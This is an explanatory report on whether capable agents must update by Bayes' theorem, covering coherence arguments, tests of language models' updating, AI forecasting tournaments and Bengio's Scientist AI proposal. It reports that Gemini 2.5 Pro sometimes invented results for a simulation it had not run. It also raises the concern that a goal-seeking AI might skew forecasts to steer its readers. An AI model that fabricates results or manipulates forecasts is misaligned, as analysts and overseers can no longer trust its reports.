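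| Bet | No report | Report but no invasion | Report and invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report, she sells a $100 ticket on invasion for $20, with a refund if no report arrives | $0 | +$20 | −$80 |
| She also pays $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if a report arrives | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| After the report, she buys a $100 ticket on invasion for $30 | No bet | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

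If she habitually underreacted, the bookmaker would reverse the two bets on invasion and leave the bet on the report as it is. She is safe only if the report moves her to 20%, the probability she had assigned to an invasion given such a report, as Bayesian updating requires.

However, the bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit only if he can predict whether she will overreact or underreact. She also has to accept either side of a bet at the same price, which Yudkowsky admits would be foolish in real life because the person choosing the side may know something she doesn't. And being safe from the bookmaker has little to do with being accurate. If invasions actually follow 90% of such reports, an analyst who moves to 20% is badly wrong even though her probabilities are consistent.

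The argument applies only to the prices she quotes before and after the report. She could get them from Bayes' theorem, from long experience or from a printed list.

### What Savage and Wald proved

Savage started from choices instead of bets at stated odds. Suppose someone can choose between winning $100 if there is an invasion and winning $100 if a ball drawn at random from a bag is red, where 20 of the 100 balls are red. If she has no preference between the two, her choices imply a 20% probability of invasion, even if she has never thought of a number. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, some set of probabilities and some scale of values will reproduce all her choices. The axioms require, for example, that she can compare any two options, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she doesn't prefer C to A.

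Savage's theorem also covers choices that matter only if a report arrives, and these reveal an agent's conditional probabilities. If she sticks to those choices after the report arrives, which is a further but fairly natural assumption, she behaves as if she had updated by Bayes' theorem.

Nothing here shows that she has probabilities in her head. Arbital makes the same point about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every one above $600,000, with no options in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. He may never have thought of either figure, and he may find putting a price on life repugnant.

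The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky credits to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to Omohundro's claim, because it concerns policies that are worse than an available alternative. A policy here is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Suppose a troop report appears before 80% of invasions and in 40% of other cases. Failing to mobilize before an invasion costs 10 units, and mobilizing needlessly costs 1. A general has four possible policies:

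| Policy | Average cost if an invasion is coming | Average cost if not | Prior probabilities of invasion for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mobilize | 10 | 0 | Below 5% |
| Mobilize only after a report | 2 | 0.4 | 5% to 23% |
| Always mobilize | 0 | 1 | Above 23% |
| Mobilize only if there is no report | 8 | 0.6 | None |

Whether or not an invasion is coming, the last policy is worse than mobilizing after a report, so it is dominated. Each of the others is the best policy for some prior. Wald showed that, in general, a policy is undominated only if a Bayesian with some prior would choose it.

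A general who mobilizes after every report because his predecessor did is therefore as-if Bayesian. He acts like someone who starts with a 10% prior, doubles the odds when a report arrives and weighs the result against the possible losses. A general who never mobilizes is as-if Bayesian too, with an implied prior below 5%. Avoiding dominated policies is a low standard, and the theorem doesn't help choose among the policies that meet it. It also takes as given the possible situations, the chance of a report in each and the losses, which are most of what an intelligence analyst is trying to find out.

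### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of these results establishes what Omohundro claimed. Savage's theorem describes agents who obey his axioms and does not concern losses. The Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent can rank the outcomes.

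Thornley mainly challenges this last assumption, known as completeness. Someone offered either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it probably won't. If she has the egg, a trader might then try to exploit her by swapping it for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

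But she doesn't have to accept both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. If she knows which trades are coming, she can follow this rule without ever acting against her preferences, and no sequence of such trades can exploit her. Yet no utility function describes her, because a utility function compares every pair of options and she leaves some pairs uncompared.

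This weakens the claim about utility more than the claim about updating, since the Dutch book for a bad update doesn't depend on ranking eggs and albums. But an agent can have gaps in its betting prices too. Suppose the overreacting analyst won't quote a single price for a $100 ticket on an invasion following a report. Before the report, she will buy it for $10 or less and sell it for $30 or more. Afterward, she raises both figures by $10. A bookmaker who buys from her at $30 before the report and sells back at $20 after it loses $10. She still overreacts, but the gap between her buying and selling prices protects her. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, include such imprecise probabilities among several alternatives to the Bayesian way of representing uncertainty.

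Some critics replied that Thornley had attacked too strict a definition of "coherence theorem". Yudkowsky's looser formula is that if an agent isn't shooting itself in the foot in some particular sense, we can view it as having some corresponding kind of coherence. The critics' point about the definition is fair, but under the looser one somebody has to judge what counts as shooting oneself in the foot. Another critic thought completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacked it and didn't look foolish. An assistant that shows a client two very different houses and declines to rank them might qualify, although the critic could answer that it is only leaving the ranking to the client.

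A more modest defense treats the theorems as describing an incentive. Grace (2021) takes this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a "coherence pressure" that may or may not change a given agent at a given time. *AI prediction case study 5* similarly points out that being exploitable doesn't by itself make a machine correct itself.

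The pressure on agents to be coherent presumably depends on how much they lose by being incoherent. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that cancels the game on tails. Arbital shows how to make money from this inconsistency. Before the toss, a person with these preferences pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble, and if the game goes ahead, pays another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million. The loss is only two cents, and hardly anyone will ever be offered these trades, so the inconsistency could survive a great deal of optimization.

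### Models instead of true-or-false claims

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the Bayesian ideal explains much about real reasoning, even as a distant goal. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he imagines a machine with a table listing the best action for everything it could observe in the next million years. It would act perfectly without thinking, and nobody would study it to learn about thought. Ngo sees the ideal Bayesian the same way, because it would have to simulate every possible universe to consider every hypothesis. One reader replied that knowing the ideal can still give people something to aim at, just as the equations for a perfect heat engine can, even though writing them on the casing of a real engine won't make it more efficient.

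Ngo later objected to Bayesians assigning probabilities to propositions that must be either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, because the Earth has mountains and a slight bulge. "The Earth is flat" is also false, so a strict Bayesian should give both a probability near zero, even though the first is far closer to the truth. Ngo would instead assign degrees of truth to whole models. In the spherical model, every point on the surface is exactly the same distance from the center, and how well that model describes the Earth is a separate question.

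Ngo thinks that most scientific work consists of building models, and that Bayes' theorem contributes almost nothing to it. If every PhD in fundamental physics had supplied one bit of usable evidence on how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, halving the remaining possibilities each time, physicists would have unified them long ago. He sees Bayesian reasoning as a special case that applies once somebody has constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is precisely true. Gelman refuses to give Newton's laws a probability because of a similar worry.

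John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that Ngo had found real problems but that degrees of truth don't help with them. If someone says a shop is 500 meters away, the useful question is how many meters off that might be, and a Bayesian can answer it by saying that the distance is probably between 450 and 550. A Bayesian can also handle vague words by treating the speaker's meaning as another unknown. Ngo answered that sometimes there is no meaning to discover. A friend who says humanity will be extinct in a century may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as human. Wentworth accepted that some uncertainty could remain even for someone who knew every physical fact about the friend, but he didn't see this as a problem. In the standard model of a gas, an observer who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure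 of the temperature.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, had more sympathy for degrees of truth, because giving a sentence such as "this sentence is false" a value of one half avoids the contradiction that follows from calling it true or false. But he didn't see how models could replace propositions. A computer program that models the weather consists of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a proposition, though not a very informative one. A set of equations is also a set of propositions.

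Wentworth and Demski seem right that a Bayesian can represent nearly anything Ngo describes. But Wentworth concedes that Bayesianism has little or nothing to offer on how to solve the problems Ngo raises, which was most of Ngo's complaint. How much this matters depends on the question. A forecaster can be scored on whether one country invades another by December, because the answer is close enough to true-or-false. The claim that "grievance" caused a rebellion is not clear-cut enough to score that way, and the political scientists who disagree about Bayesian process tracing spent much of their argument on what such a hypothesis means.

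### Probabilities set by a market

In 2026 Ngo proposed building a theory of scientific reasoning on Garrabrant induction, also known as logical induction. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for reasoners who, unlike a perfect Bayesian, don't know every mathematical truth. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each digit a 10% chance.

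Garrabrant induction works like a prediction market in mathematical statements. Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if somebody proves the statement. The traders are computer programs, and the method gradually admits every program that runs in polynomial time, starting each with a limited budget. Each day, the method finds prices at which the traders' combined bets can't make a significant profit, whatever the outcome, and uses those prices as its probabilities. As proofs come in, successful traders grow richer and have more influence on later prices.

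A trader can be very simple. If the ticket for "A or B" costs 35 cents and the ticket for A costs 40, a program can buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and make at least 5 cents without estimating how likely A or B is. In the long run, such programs push the prices toward consistency with the rules of probability, but the prices may still be inconsistent on any particular day.

This market would do Bayesian updating if every trader spent all their money on "yes" and "no" tickets, divided in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one thinks a statement 80% likely to be proved while the other thinks it 40% likely. Together they put $60 on "yes" and $40 on "no", so a "yes" ticket costs 60 cents. If the statement is proved, the traders end up with about $67 and $33. A Bayesian who began with 50% on each of two hypotheses, which gave the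 statement those same probabilities, would end with about 67% and 33%.

A Bayesian hypothesis needs a likelihood for every piece of evidence, but one of Garrabrant's traders can bet on number theory and not on geometry. Several traders can be right at once, unlike Bayesian hypotheses, which exclude one another. New traders keep arriving, so nobody has to list them all at the start. Prices can also change without new outside evidence, when a new trader finds a pattern in old results.

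Ngo noticed that these traders resemble scientific theories, which also specialize, overlap and appear late. He suggests running the market on observations of the world and treating a trader's wealth as something like a theory's degree of truth. He acknowledges that a lot is missing. Traders earn money only from new outcomes, while a good new theory should get some credit for explaining old ones. Scientists can improve a theory without losing the credit it has earned, but Garrabrant's traders can't pass their wealth to a corrected version. Wealth also has to be shared, so if a theory's money were split among ten nearly identical versions, each would have a tenth of the wealth despite being just as true. One reader added that the method divides its budget among traders largely arbitrarily, so wealth may not mean very much even in the original version.

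Garrabrant induction matters for Omohundro's argument even if Ngo's extension fails. No efficient trader can keep taking money from a Garrabrant inductor indefinitely while risking only a limited amount, so the inductor avoids a large class of exploitation without updating by Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky's argument can accommodate this, because one version of his prediction refers to a bounded form of rationality that handles logical uncertainty. But if that form of rationality counts as Bayesian, the claim that capable agents will be Bayesian is much weaker than it sounds.

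### Do language models update correctly?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can be asked for their probabilities. Any revision of a probability is consistent with Bayes' rule under some likelihood ratio, so a fair test of Bayesian updating has to get its likelihoods independently of the revision. It also helps to define "belief" narrowly. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring whether models give in to their users, uses the word only for the probabilities a model states, not for anything inside it.

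*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. This trend fits Yudkowsky's argument, but results from early models don't show how far it will continue.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first looked for Dutch books in models' answers to 30 sets of forecasting questions. The probabilities of all outcomes should add up to 100%, a broader event should never be less likely than a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, most models broke each rule more than half the time. When they asked related questions in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro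 broke a rule in 10% of the sets, and the smaller Gemma-4-31B did so in one of the 30.

These models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers, but they had no stable set of beliefs across conversations. Yudkowsky expects optimization to remove large, predictable inconsistencies like this one, which a bookmaker could have profited from by opening several chats. Training probably didn't penalize the inconsistency, since users rarely compare answers across conversations.

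Filbry and colleagues tested updating with two games. In ProteinWorld, the model had to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to by running up to six experiments. The names were fictional, so it couldn't rely on memory, and the instructions supplied the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. The other game was 20 Questions about animals. Nobody can list the likelihood of every answer for every animal, so the researchers asked the model itself how likely each answer would be for an otter, a horse and so on. They combined those likelihoods by Bayes' theorem and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers.

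The results depended heavily on whether the model could work through the problem before answering, a feature known as reasoning:

| Game | Immediate answer | With reasoning | With reasoning and computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | Over 30 points behind a Bayesian program | Much closer, with the best model mostly consistent for up to 10 questions | No test |
| ProteinWorld, simple version | Over 30 points behind | Nearly exact | No test |
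| ProteinWorld, version with no exact formula | No test | Large errors | Nearly exact |

"Points" here means percentage points of probability on the correct answer. Two of the five models in the first column, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4, date from 2024 and had no reasoning mode, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The other three were newer, but they also failed when they had to answer immediately. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B kept up with the Bayesian program throughout the simple protein game. Its remaining mistakes, like those of the other reasoning models, were arithmetic errors.

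In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation. Without access to code, it sometimes made up results for a simulation it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so its errors without code are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

These models did well by carrying out the formal calculation rather than by having a good feel for evidence, which is almost the reverse of the pattern in human experts. They performed nearly perfectly when the instructions supplied the likelihoods, but were less reliable over long sequences when they had to supply the likelihoods themselves, as an analyst would.

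Neither game tested whether the models' revisions were predictable in advance, the flaw the bookmaker exploited in the overreacting analyst. Filbry and colleagues cite related work from 2024 in which models violated exchangeability: the order of the evidence affected their answers when it shouldn't have. A direct test would be simple. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 20%, gives a certain report a 30% chance of appearing, and moves to 40% whenever the report appears. It should then fall to about 11% when the report doesn't appear. If it stays at 20%, anyone can predict that its probability will rise on average.

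### Training on a Bayesian's answers

A model can also learn to act like a Bayesian without writing out the calculation. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-2 9B, an older, fairly small model, recommended flights. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights for a user, then saw which one the user preferred. It had to infer from the user's choices how much they cared about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

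One copy of the model was trained on the flights that users really wanted, and another on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' theorem, including its mistakes. On new examples, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true answers. The original model's agreement was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The program's recommendations probably worked better as training data because nobody could know the correct answer in the early rounds, so the program's best guess better reflected how much the evidence showed.

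To look for a mechanism, the researchers estimated the model's "beliefs" about the user's preferences from the activity in its middle layers. When they replaced part of that activity with the pattern for a different belief, the Bayesian-trained copy changed or kept its recommendation as the new belief required 77% of the time, averaged over cases where it should change and cases where it shouldn't. The other copy did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. So besides producing the right outputs, the Bayesian-trained copy contained something like a belief, which partly determined its recommendations.

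How the model formed the belief is less clear. A Bayesian can update after each round or combine all the evidence at the end and get the same answer. The researchers blocked the connections needed for one method or the other. Agreement with the Bayesian program fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 56% when it could only update from round to round. The model seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end, though it needs connections that both restrictions removed.

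Every test set consisted of flight recommendations, so this experiment can't show whether the training transfers to new tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave that to future work. The gap is important because a general habit of weighing evidence would support the claim about capable agents much better than skill at inferring people's flight preferences.

### What human experts can tell us about machines

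A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* who had spent ten years as a data journalist asked why people rarely use explicit Bayesian calculation to decide important practical questions. The commenter is right that they rarely do. Good reporters, analysts and forecasters manage without the formal procedure, so competence doesn't require it.

However, Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted only as-if behavior, and in agents under much stronger pressure than people face. The human evidence on as-if behavior is mixed. The more accurate forecasters' revisions added up to about the amount a Bayesian's would, but the trainee analysts' answers to the tribes puzzle were far from correct. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that people apply Bayes' theorem in their heads. Colombo and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from the success of Bayesian models of perception and learning. They suggest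 that scientists may favor such models partly because statistics and machine learning offer so many ready-made tools for them.

People also avoid the calculation for reasons that don't apply to machines. An analyst who has to judge 120 likelihoods will be tired and probably inconsistent by the end. A language model can produce 120 numbers in seconds, record them all and run the arithmetic without error. It also has no career concerns. An experimenter can ask it the same question in a thousand fresh conversations. This would avoid the problem the CIA had when its analysts already knew how the missile crisis ended, unless the model's training data included the ending. If labor were the main reason people rarely use the formal method, capable machines should use it far more often.

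Other obstacles are the same for people and machines. A machine can overlook a hypothesis or fail to learn that two sources attended the same briefing, and it can't completely model the world it is part of. It can also produce 120 likelihoods that are all badly wrong, which faster arithmetic won't fix. The models that played ProteinWorld had every likelihood they needed available to them, but the two sides in the COVID-19 debate disagreed by a factor of 2,000 about a single likelihood.

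Human practice is therefore weak evidence about whether machines will do Bayesian calculations, but better evidence about where those calculations will help them. A capable agent may well use Bayes' theorem when somebody has defined the problem, as Gemini did when it had code to run. In the rest of its work, it might look Bayesian only to an observer who is generous in deciding what its priors and likelihoods were.

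## Designing AI decision support

An AI tool can take over different parts of an analyst's work. A tool designed as an assistant checks the analyst's reasoning for gaps and leaves the judgment to her. One designed as a calculator applies Bayes' theorem to probabilities she supplies. One designed as a forecaster gathers the evidence itself and produces its own probability.

### One warning problem, three tools

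Suppose an analyst has to judge whether one country will invade another in the next 30 days. She starts at 10% and assumes that if no invasion is coming, the army is holding an exercise. Her file contains a satellite picture of troops moving toward the border and two newspaper articles about new field hospitals there. She hasn't noticed that the second article rewrites the first. Nor has she thought that the government might be bluffing. If she had, she would have used these figures:

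| | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of the troop movements | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Chance of an article about field hospitals | 60% | 20% | 60% |

If the troop movements and the hospitals are conditionally independent, the probability of invasion depends on which of her two mistakes she corrects:

| | Counting both articles | Counting the second as a copy |
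|---|---|---|
| Invasion or exercise only | 67% | 40% |
| Bluff included | 23% | 20% |

The right answer on these numbers is 20%. Overlooking the bluff does more damage than counting the article twice.

When she uses an AI assistant, she gives it the question, the file and her draft. The assistant identifies sentences that the articles share, lists other explanations for the same evidence, and prompts her to list what she would expect to see before an invasion but not during a bluff. It might suggest finding out whether the hospitals have received blood supplies. If they are 70% likely to receive blood before an invasion, 5% in an exercise and 10% in a bluff, finding blood would raise the probability of an invasion from 20% to 67%, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to 8%. She can check each suggestion by opening the articles or asking a logistics expert, but those checks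 won't show her what the assistant left out. If it never lists a bluff as an explanation, she will probably miss that possibility too.

With a calculator, she has to supply the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods, and judge which items are independent. The software prompts for each of these in turn, flags priors that don't add up to 100%, and computes 67%. The usual sensitivity check wouldn't help her, because varying the prior from 5% to 20% gives results from 49% to 82%, all far above the right answer. But a colleague reading the table might ask why the hospitals have two rows and why there is no column for a bluff. The written record had the same benefit in the CIA's 1969 trial.

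When the system is a forecaster, she supplies the question and any secret material it can't find by searching. Using her figures, it would issue 20% if it caught both mistakes and 67% if it caught neither, and she couldn't tell from the number alone which had happened. An explanation would help if it accurately described how the system reached the figure. Otherwise she has to rely on the system's track record, which takes time to build. If events it rates at 20% really happen 30% of the time, seven or eight out of 25 should occur instead of five, a difference that could easily be luck.

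### The accuracy of AI forecasters

AI forecasters became about as accurate as the best human forecasters in 2026, at least on the kinds of question that tournaments ask. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. (ForecastBench uses a version of the score in which always answering 50% earns 0.25.)

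By July 2026, a little earlier than expected, AI systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Those questions test judgment better than the other half of the benchmark, which the institute generates automatically from data such as share prices. The generated questions can often be answered largely by looking up a base rate.

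The human predictions in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last surveyed superforecasters. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions that the AI systems answer. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters also worried that, with so many systems entering, one would eventually beat the human score by chance. It was published by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and so has a commercial interest in human forecasters. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

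A system that sees the market price can also do well on market questions by staying close to that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no entrant, including the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of entrants. Scores on market questions are therefore little evidence of how well a system would forecast questions that have no market, which include most intelligence questions.

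The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team made up of the best bots against a team of professionals. Zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
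| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (*p* = 0.935), though they took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

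Results from 2025 are already a poor guide. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding by Nel that leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity with superforecasters in November 2025, but it tested its system on past events, so the search results could have revealed the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that its live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market's. The later tournaments corrected both weaknesses.

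### Do the best systems use Bayes' theorem?

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a typical AI forecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Cassi's program breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, told the institute that it uses several agents to gather evidence and generate different perspectives. *AIA Forecaster* calls search arguably the most important component.

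None of these descriptions includes a step that multiplies prior odds by likelihood ratios. Tim Minto likewise made hundreds of accurate revisions without Bayes' formula. However, the descriptions are short, the companies keep the details secret, and a model may do some Bayesian arithmetic while reasoning about a particular question. So explicit updating doesn't seem necessary for top-level accuracy, but these results don't show whether adding it would help.

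AI might not help with Bayesian updating yet. Updating requires likelihoods, which are conditional probabilities, such as the chance of field hospitals if the government is bluffing, and conditional questions seem to be harder for AI than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were working on a new measurement.

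In the warning problem, suppose a model correctly lists a bluff as a possibility but puts the chance of field hospitals during one at 20% instead of 60%, because it underestimates how much effort a bluffer will make. The calculated probability of invasion then rises from 20% to 33%. The same model might have given a better figure if asked directly how likely an invasion was. Breaking a forecast into likelihoods makes it easier to inspect, but until the new results arrive, a developer shouldn't assume that it also makes the forecast more accurate.

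### Scientist AI

The strongest case for building Bayesian reasoning into AI systems comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. His argument is mainly about safety. Companies train chatbots to imitate people and then reward them for answers people like, and Bengio fears this teaches them to pursue goals nobody chose. A system with goals might skew a forecast to influence what its reader does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would only predict.

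The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that any statement is true given everything in its training data. Its target is a Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. This prior is close to the universal prior, which no program can compute, so the Predictor would have to approximate the posterior.

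Before training, software would rewrite the data so that claims aren't treated as facts. The article in the warning problem would become "This newspaper reported on Tuesday that field hospitals had opened." Whether the hospitals had opened would be a separate statement with its own probability. If two newspapers report the same thing, the Predictor can then consider both that the hospitals opened and that the papers copied the same press release. The analyst missed this distinction between what was reported and what happened, but it would be built into the statements the system uses.

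For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, would propose intermediate statements such as "the government is bluffing". The Predictor would assign each one a probability and average over them to get its answer. Readers could then see which statements the forecast depended on, whereas ordinary forecasters don't guarantee that they can.

The training process must never reward a prediction for its effects. If the system warns of an invasion and the warning deters it, training must neither reward nor penalize the system for the deterrence. The system may still predict such effects, and sometimes has to. Suppose that publishing a warning makes the other government hesitate, so that the probability of invasion is 60% minus half of the figure the system publishes. Then 40% is the only figure that will still be right after publication. If several figures would still be right after publication,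 separate code with written, auditable rules would choose among them.

The same code would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the odds of some specified harm too much. For example, if the Predictor estimated a 1% chance of harm without the answer and 3% with it, the odds would roughly triple, and a system that allowed them to double at most would withhold the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group possible Predictors by how far their answers depart overall from the correct posterior, and argue that very few in each group would make the coordinated errors needed to let a serious harm through. If at most one in a million Predictors in any group were dangerous before training, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common within the group, the chance of getting one would be at most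 one in a thousand. The multiplication is sound, but in practice nobody can directly compute the initial proportion or how much training increases it. Testers could refute an optimistic estimate by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the estimate right.

LawZero has funding but does not yet have a product. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the C$300 million will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to estimate whether another AI system's action could cause harm and to block it if the risk is too high, which is a very different task from advising an intelligence analyst. The 2026 paper lists what the data-rewriting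 software must achieve but leaves open how to build it.

### Objections to an explicitly Bayesian machine

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computing an exact posterior over every causal model of the world is intractable. They claim accuracy only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and would handle the remaining error with safety margins and by withholding uncertain answers. They add that a poor approximation doesn't by itself give the system a reason to influence the world.

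That last reply addresses hidden goals well, but a badly wrong probability is just as bad for an analyst when it is unintended. Withholding an answer may not help her either. The safety analysis assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence carries its own risk need separate treatment. Warning of an invasion is plainly such a setting. Since approximate inference can be as hard as exact inference in the worst case, LawZero will also have to show that the questions people care about are easier than the worst case.

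A second objection is that the accuracy argument requires a correct causal model to be among those the system considers possible. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by allowing hypotheses in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length, so that any known scientific theory could be included. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which discusses an earlier bound of Bengio's, treats the requirement as a subject for further research rather than an embarrassing flaw.

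The defense is stronger than Savage's catch-all, because "the government is bluffing" would have a definite prior. But a hypothesis with a prior can still be left out of the calculation. With limited time, the Explainer would propose a small sample of statements, and if the bluff wasn't among them, the averaged forecast could be much the same as the analyst's. An auditor reading the sample could notice the omission, but only if they thought of the bluff themselves. The system therefore still needs people who are good at finding explanations, or a separate assistant whose only job is to find them.

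Checking is harder if the system has information it can't put into words, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI would reduce this problem by making the stated reasons feed into the answer, so that an explanation written only to sound good would make the answer less accurate during training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial solution. They also exclude honest mistakes from their safety guarantee, the kind that ruined most of the analyses in this report.

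*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the separate worry that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. Bengio and colleagues make clear that the bound does not protect against people who build an agent around an honest Predictor.

### Labor and elicitation

AI removes most of the labor that made Bayesian updating unattractive. A machine can rescore old evidence every morning and redo the whole table when someone adds a hypothesis. In Alexander's example, ten yes-or-no variables can combine in 1,024 ways. That is too many forecasts to ask of a person, but a machine can produce them for a modest fee. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question.

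Software only partly solves elicitation. It can question an analyst, restate percentages as counts of cases, and flag contradictions in her answers. It can also draft the likelihoods. But she may know things that appear in no document, such as how nervous a particular source is, and that knowledge is often the reason for asking her. If she merely approves the software's draft, the table of likelihoods will look like expert judgment but will only be the software's forecast in a longer form.

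BARD's good results give reason for optimism about calculators, but a trial of AI support would need messier files. Researchers could give analysts real cases that were resolved after the model's training data ended, using files that contain some duplicate reports and never mention an important explanation. Some analysts would work alone, and others would use an assistant, a calculator or a forecaster. Besides scoring the probabilities, the researchers should count how many people in each group found the explanation and the duplicates, and how many accepted a bad suggestion.

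No results of that kind exist yet, so the following advice is untested and inferred from how people perform without AI. An analyst should probably write down her own estimate before seeing a machine's, so that the two stay partly independent. An assistant seems worth using on almost any important question, because its suggestions are easy to check and it addresses the errors that did the most damage in the warning problem. A calculator makes sense for the two or three strongest items of evidence, or when colleagues disagree and don't know why. A forecaster is most useful as a second opinion on questions like those it has been scored on.

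### Readers, precision and shared errors

Probabilities that are easy to produce won't help if officials ignore them, as Israeli officials did in 1975. Alexander still finds it hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously. Attaching the number to a decision might help, although this advice is also untested. The difference between 20% and 23% doesn't matter to a minister who would reinforce the border at any risk above 15%, but he does need to know that a search for blood supplies could bring the figure down to 8%.

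AI systems also make it easy to be too precise. A system can output 21.3% as easily as "about 20%", and readers may take the decimal as a sign of care. Asking it the same question 50 times and reporting the spread shows how much its answers vary at random, but not how far off they all might be. If the system leaves out the possibility of a bluff, its answers could cluster tightly around 40% and all be wrong.

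Asking several models has a similar weakness if they learned from similar data and read the same news. Suppose each model's forecast is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are independent, averaging ten models cuts the typical error to about 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 8, and adding more models can't bring it below 7.7. These figures are illustrative, since the correlation varies by subject.

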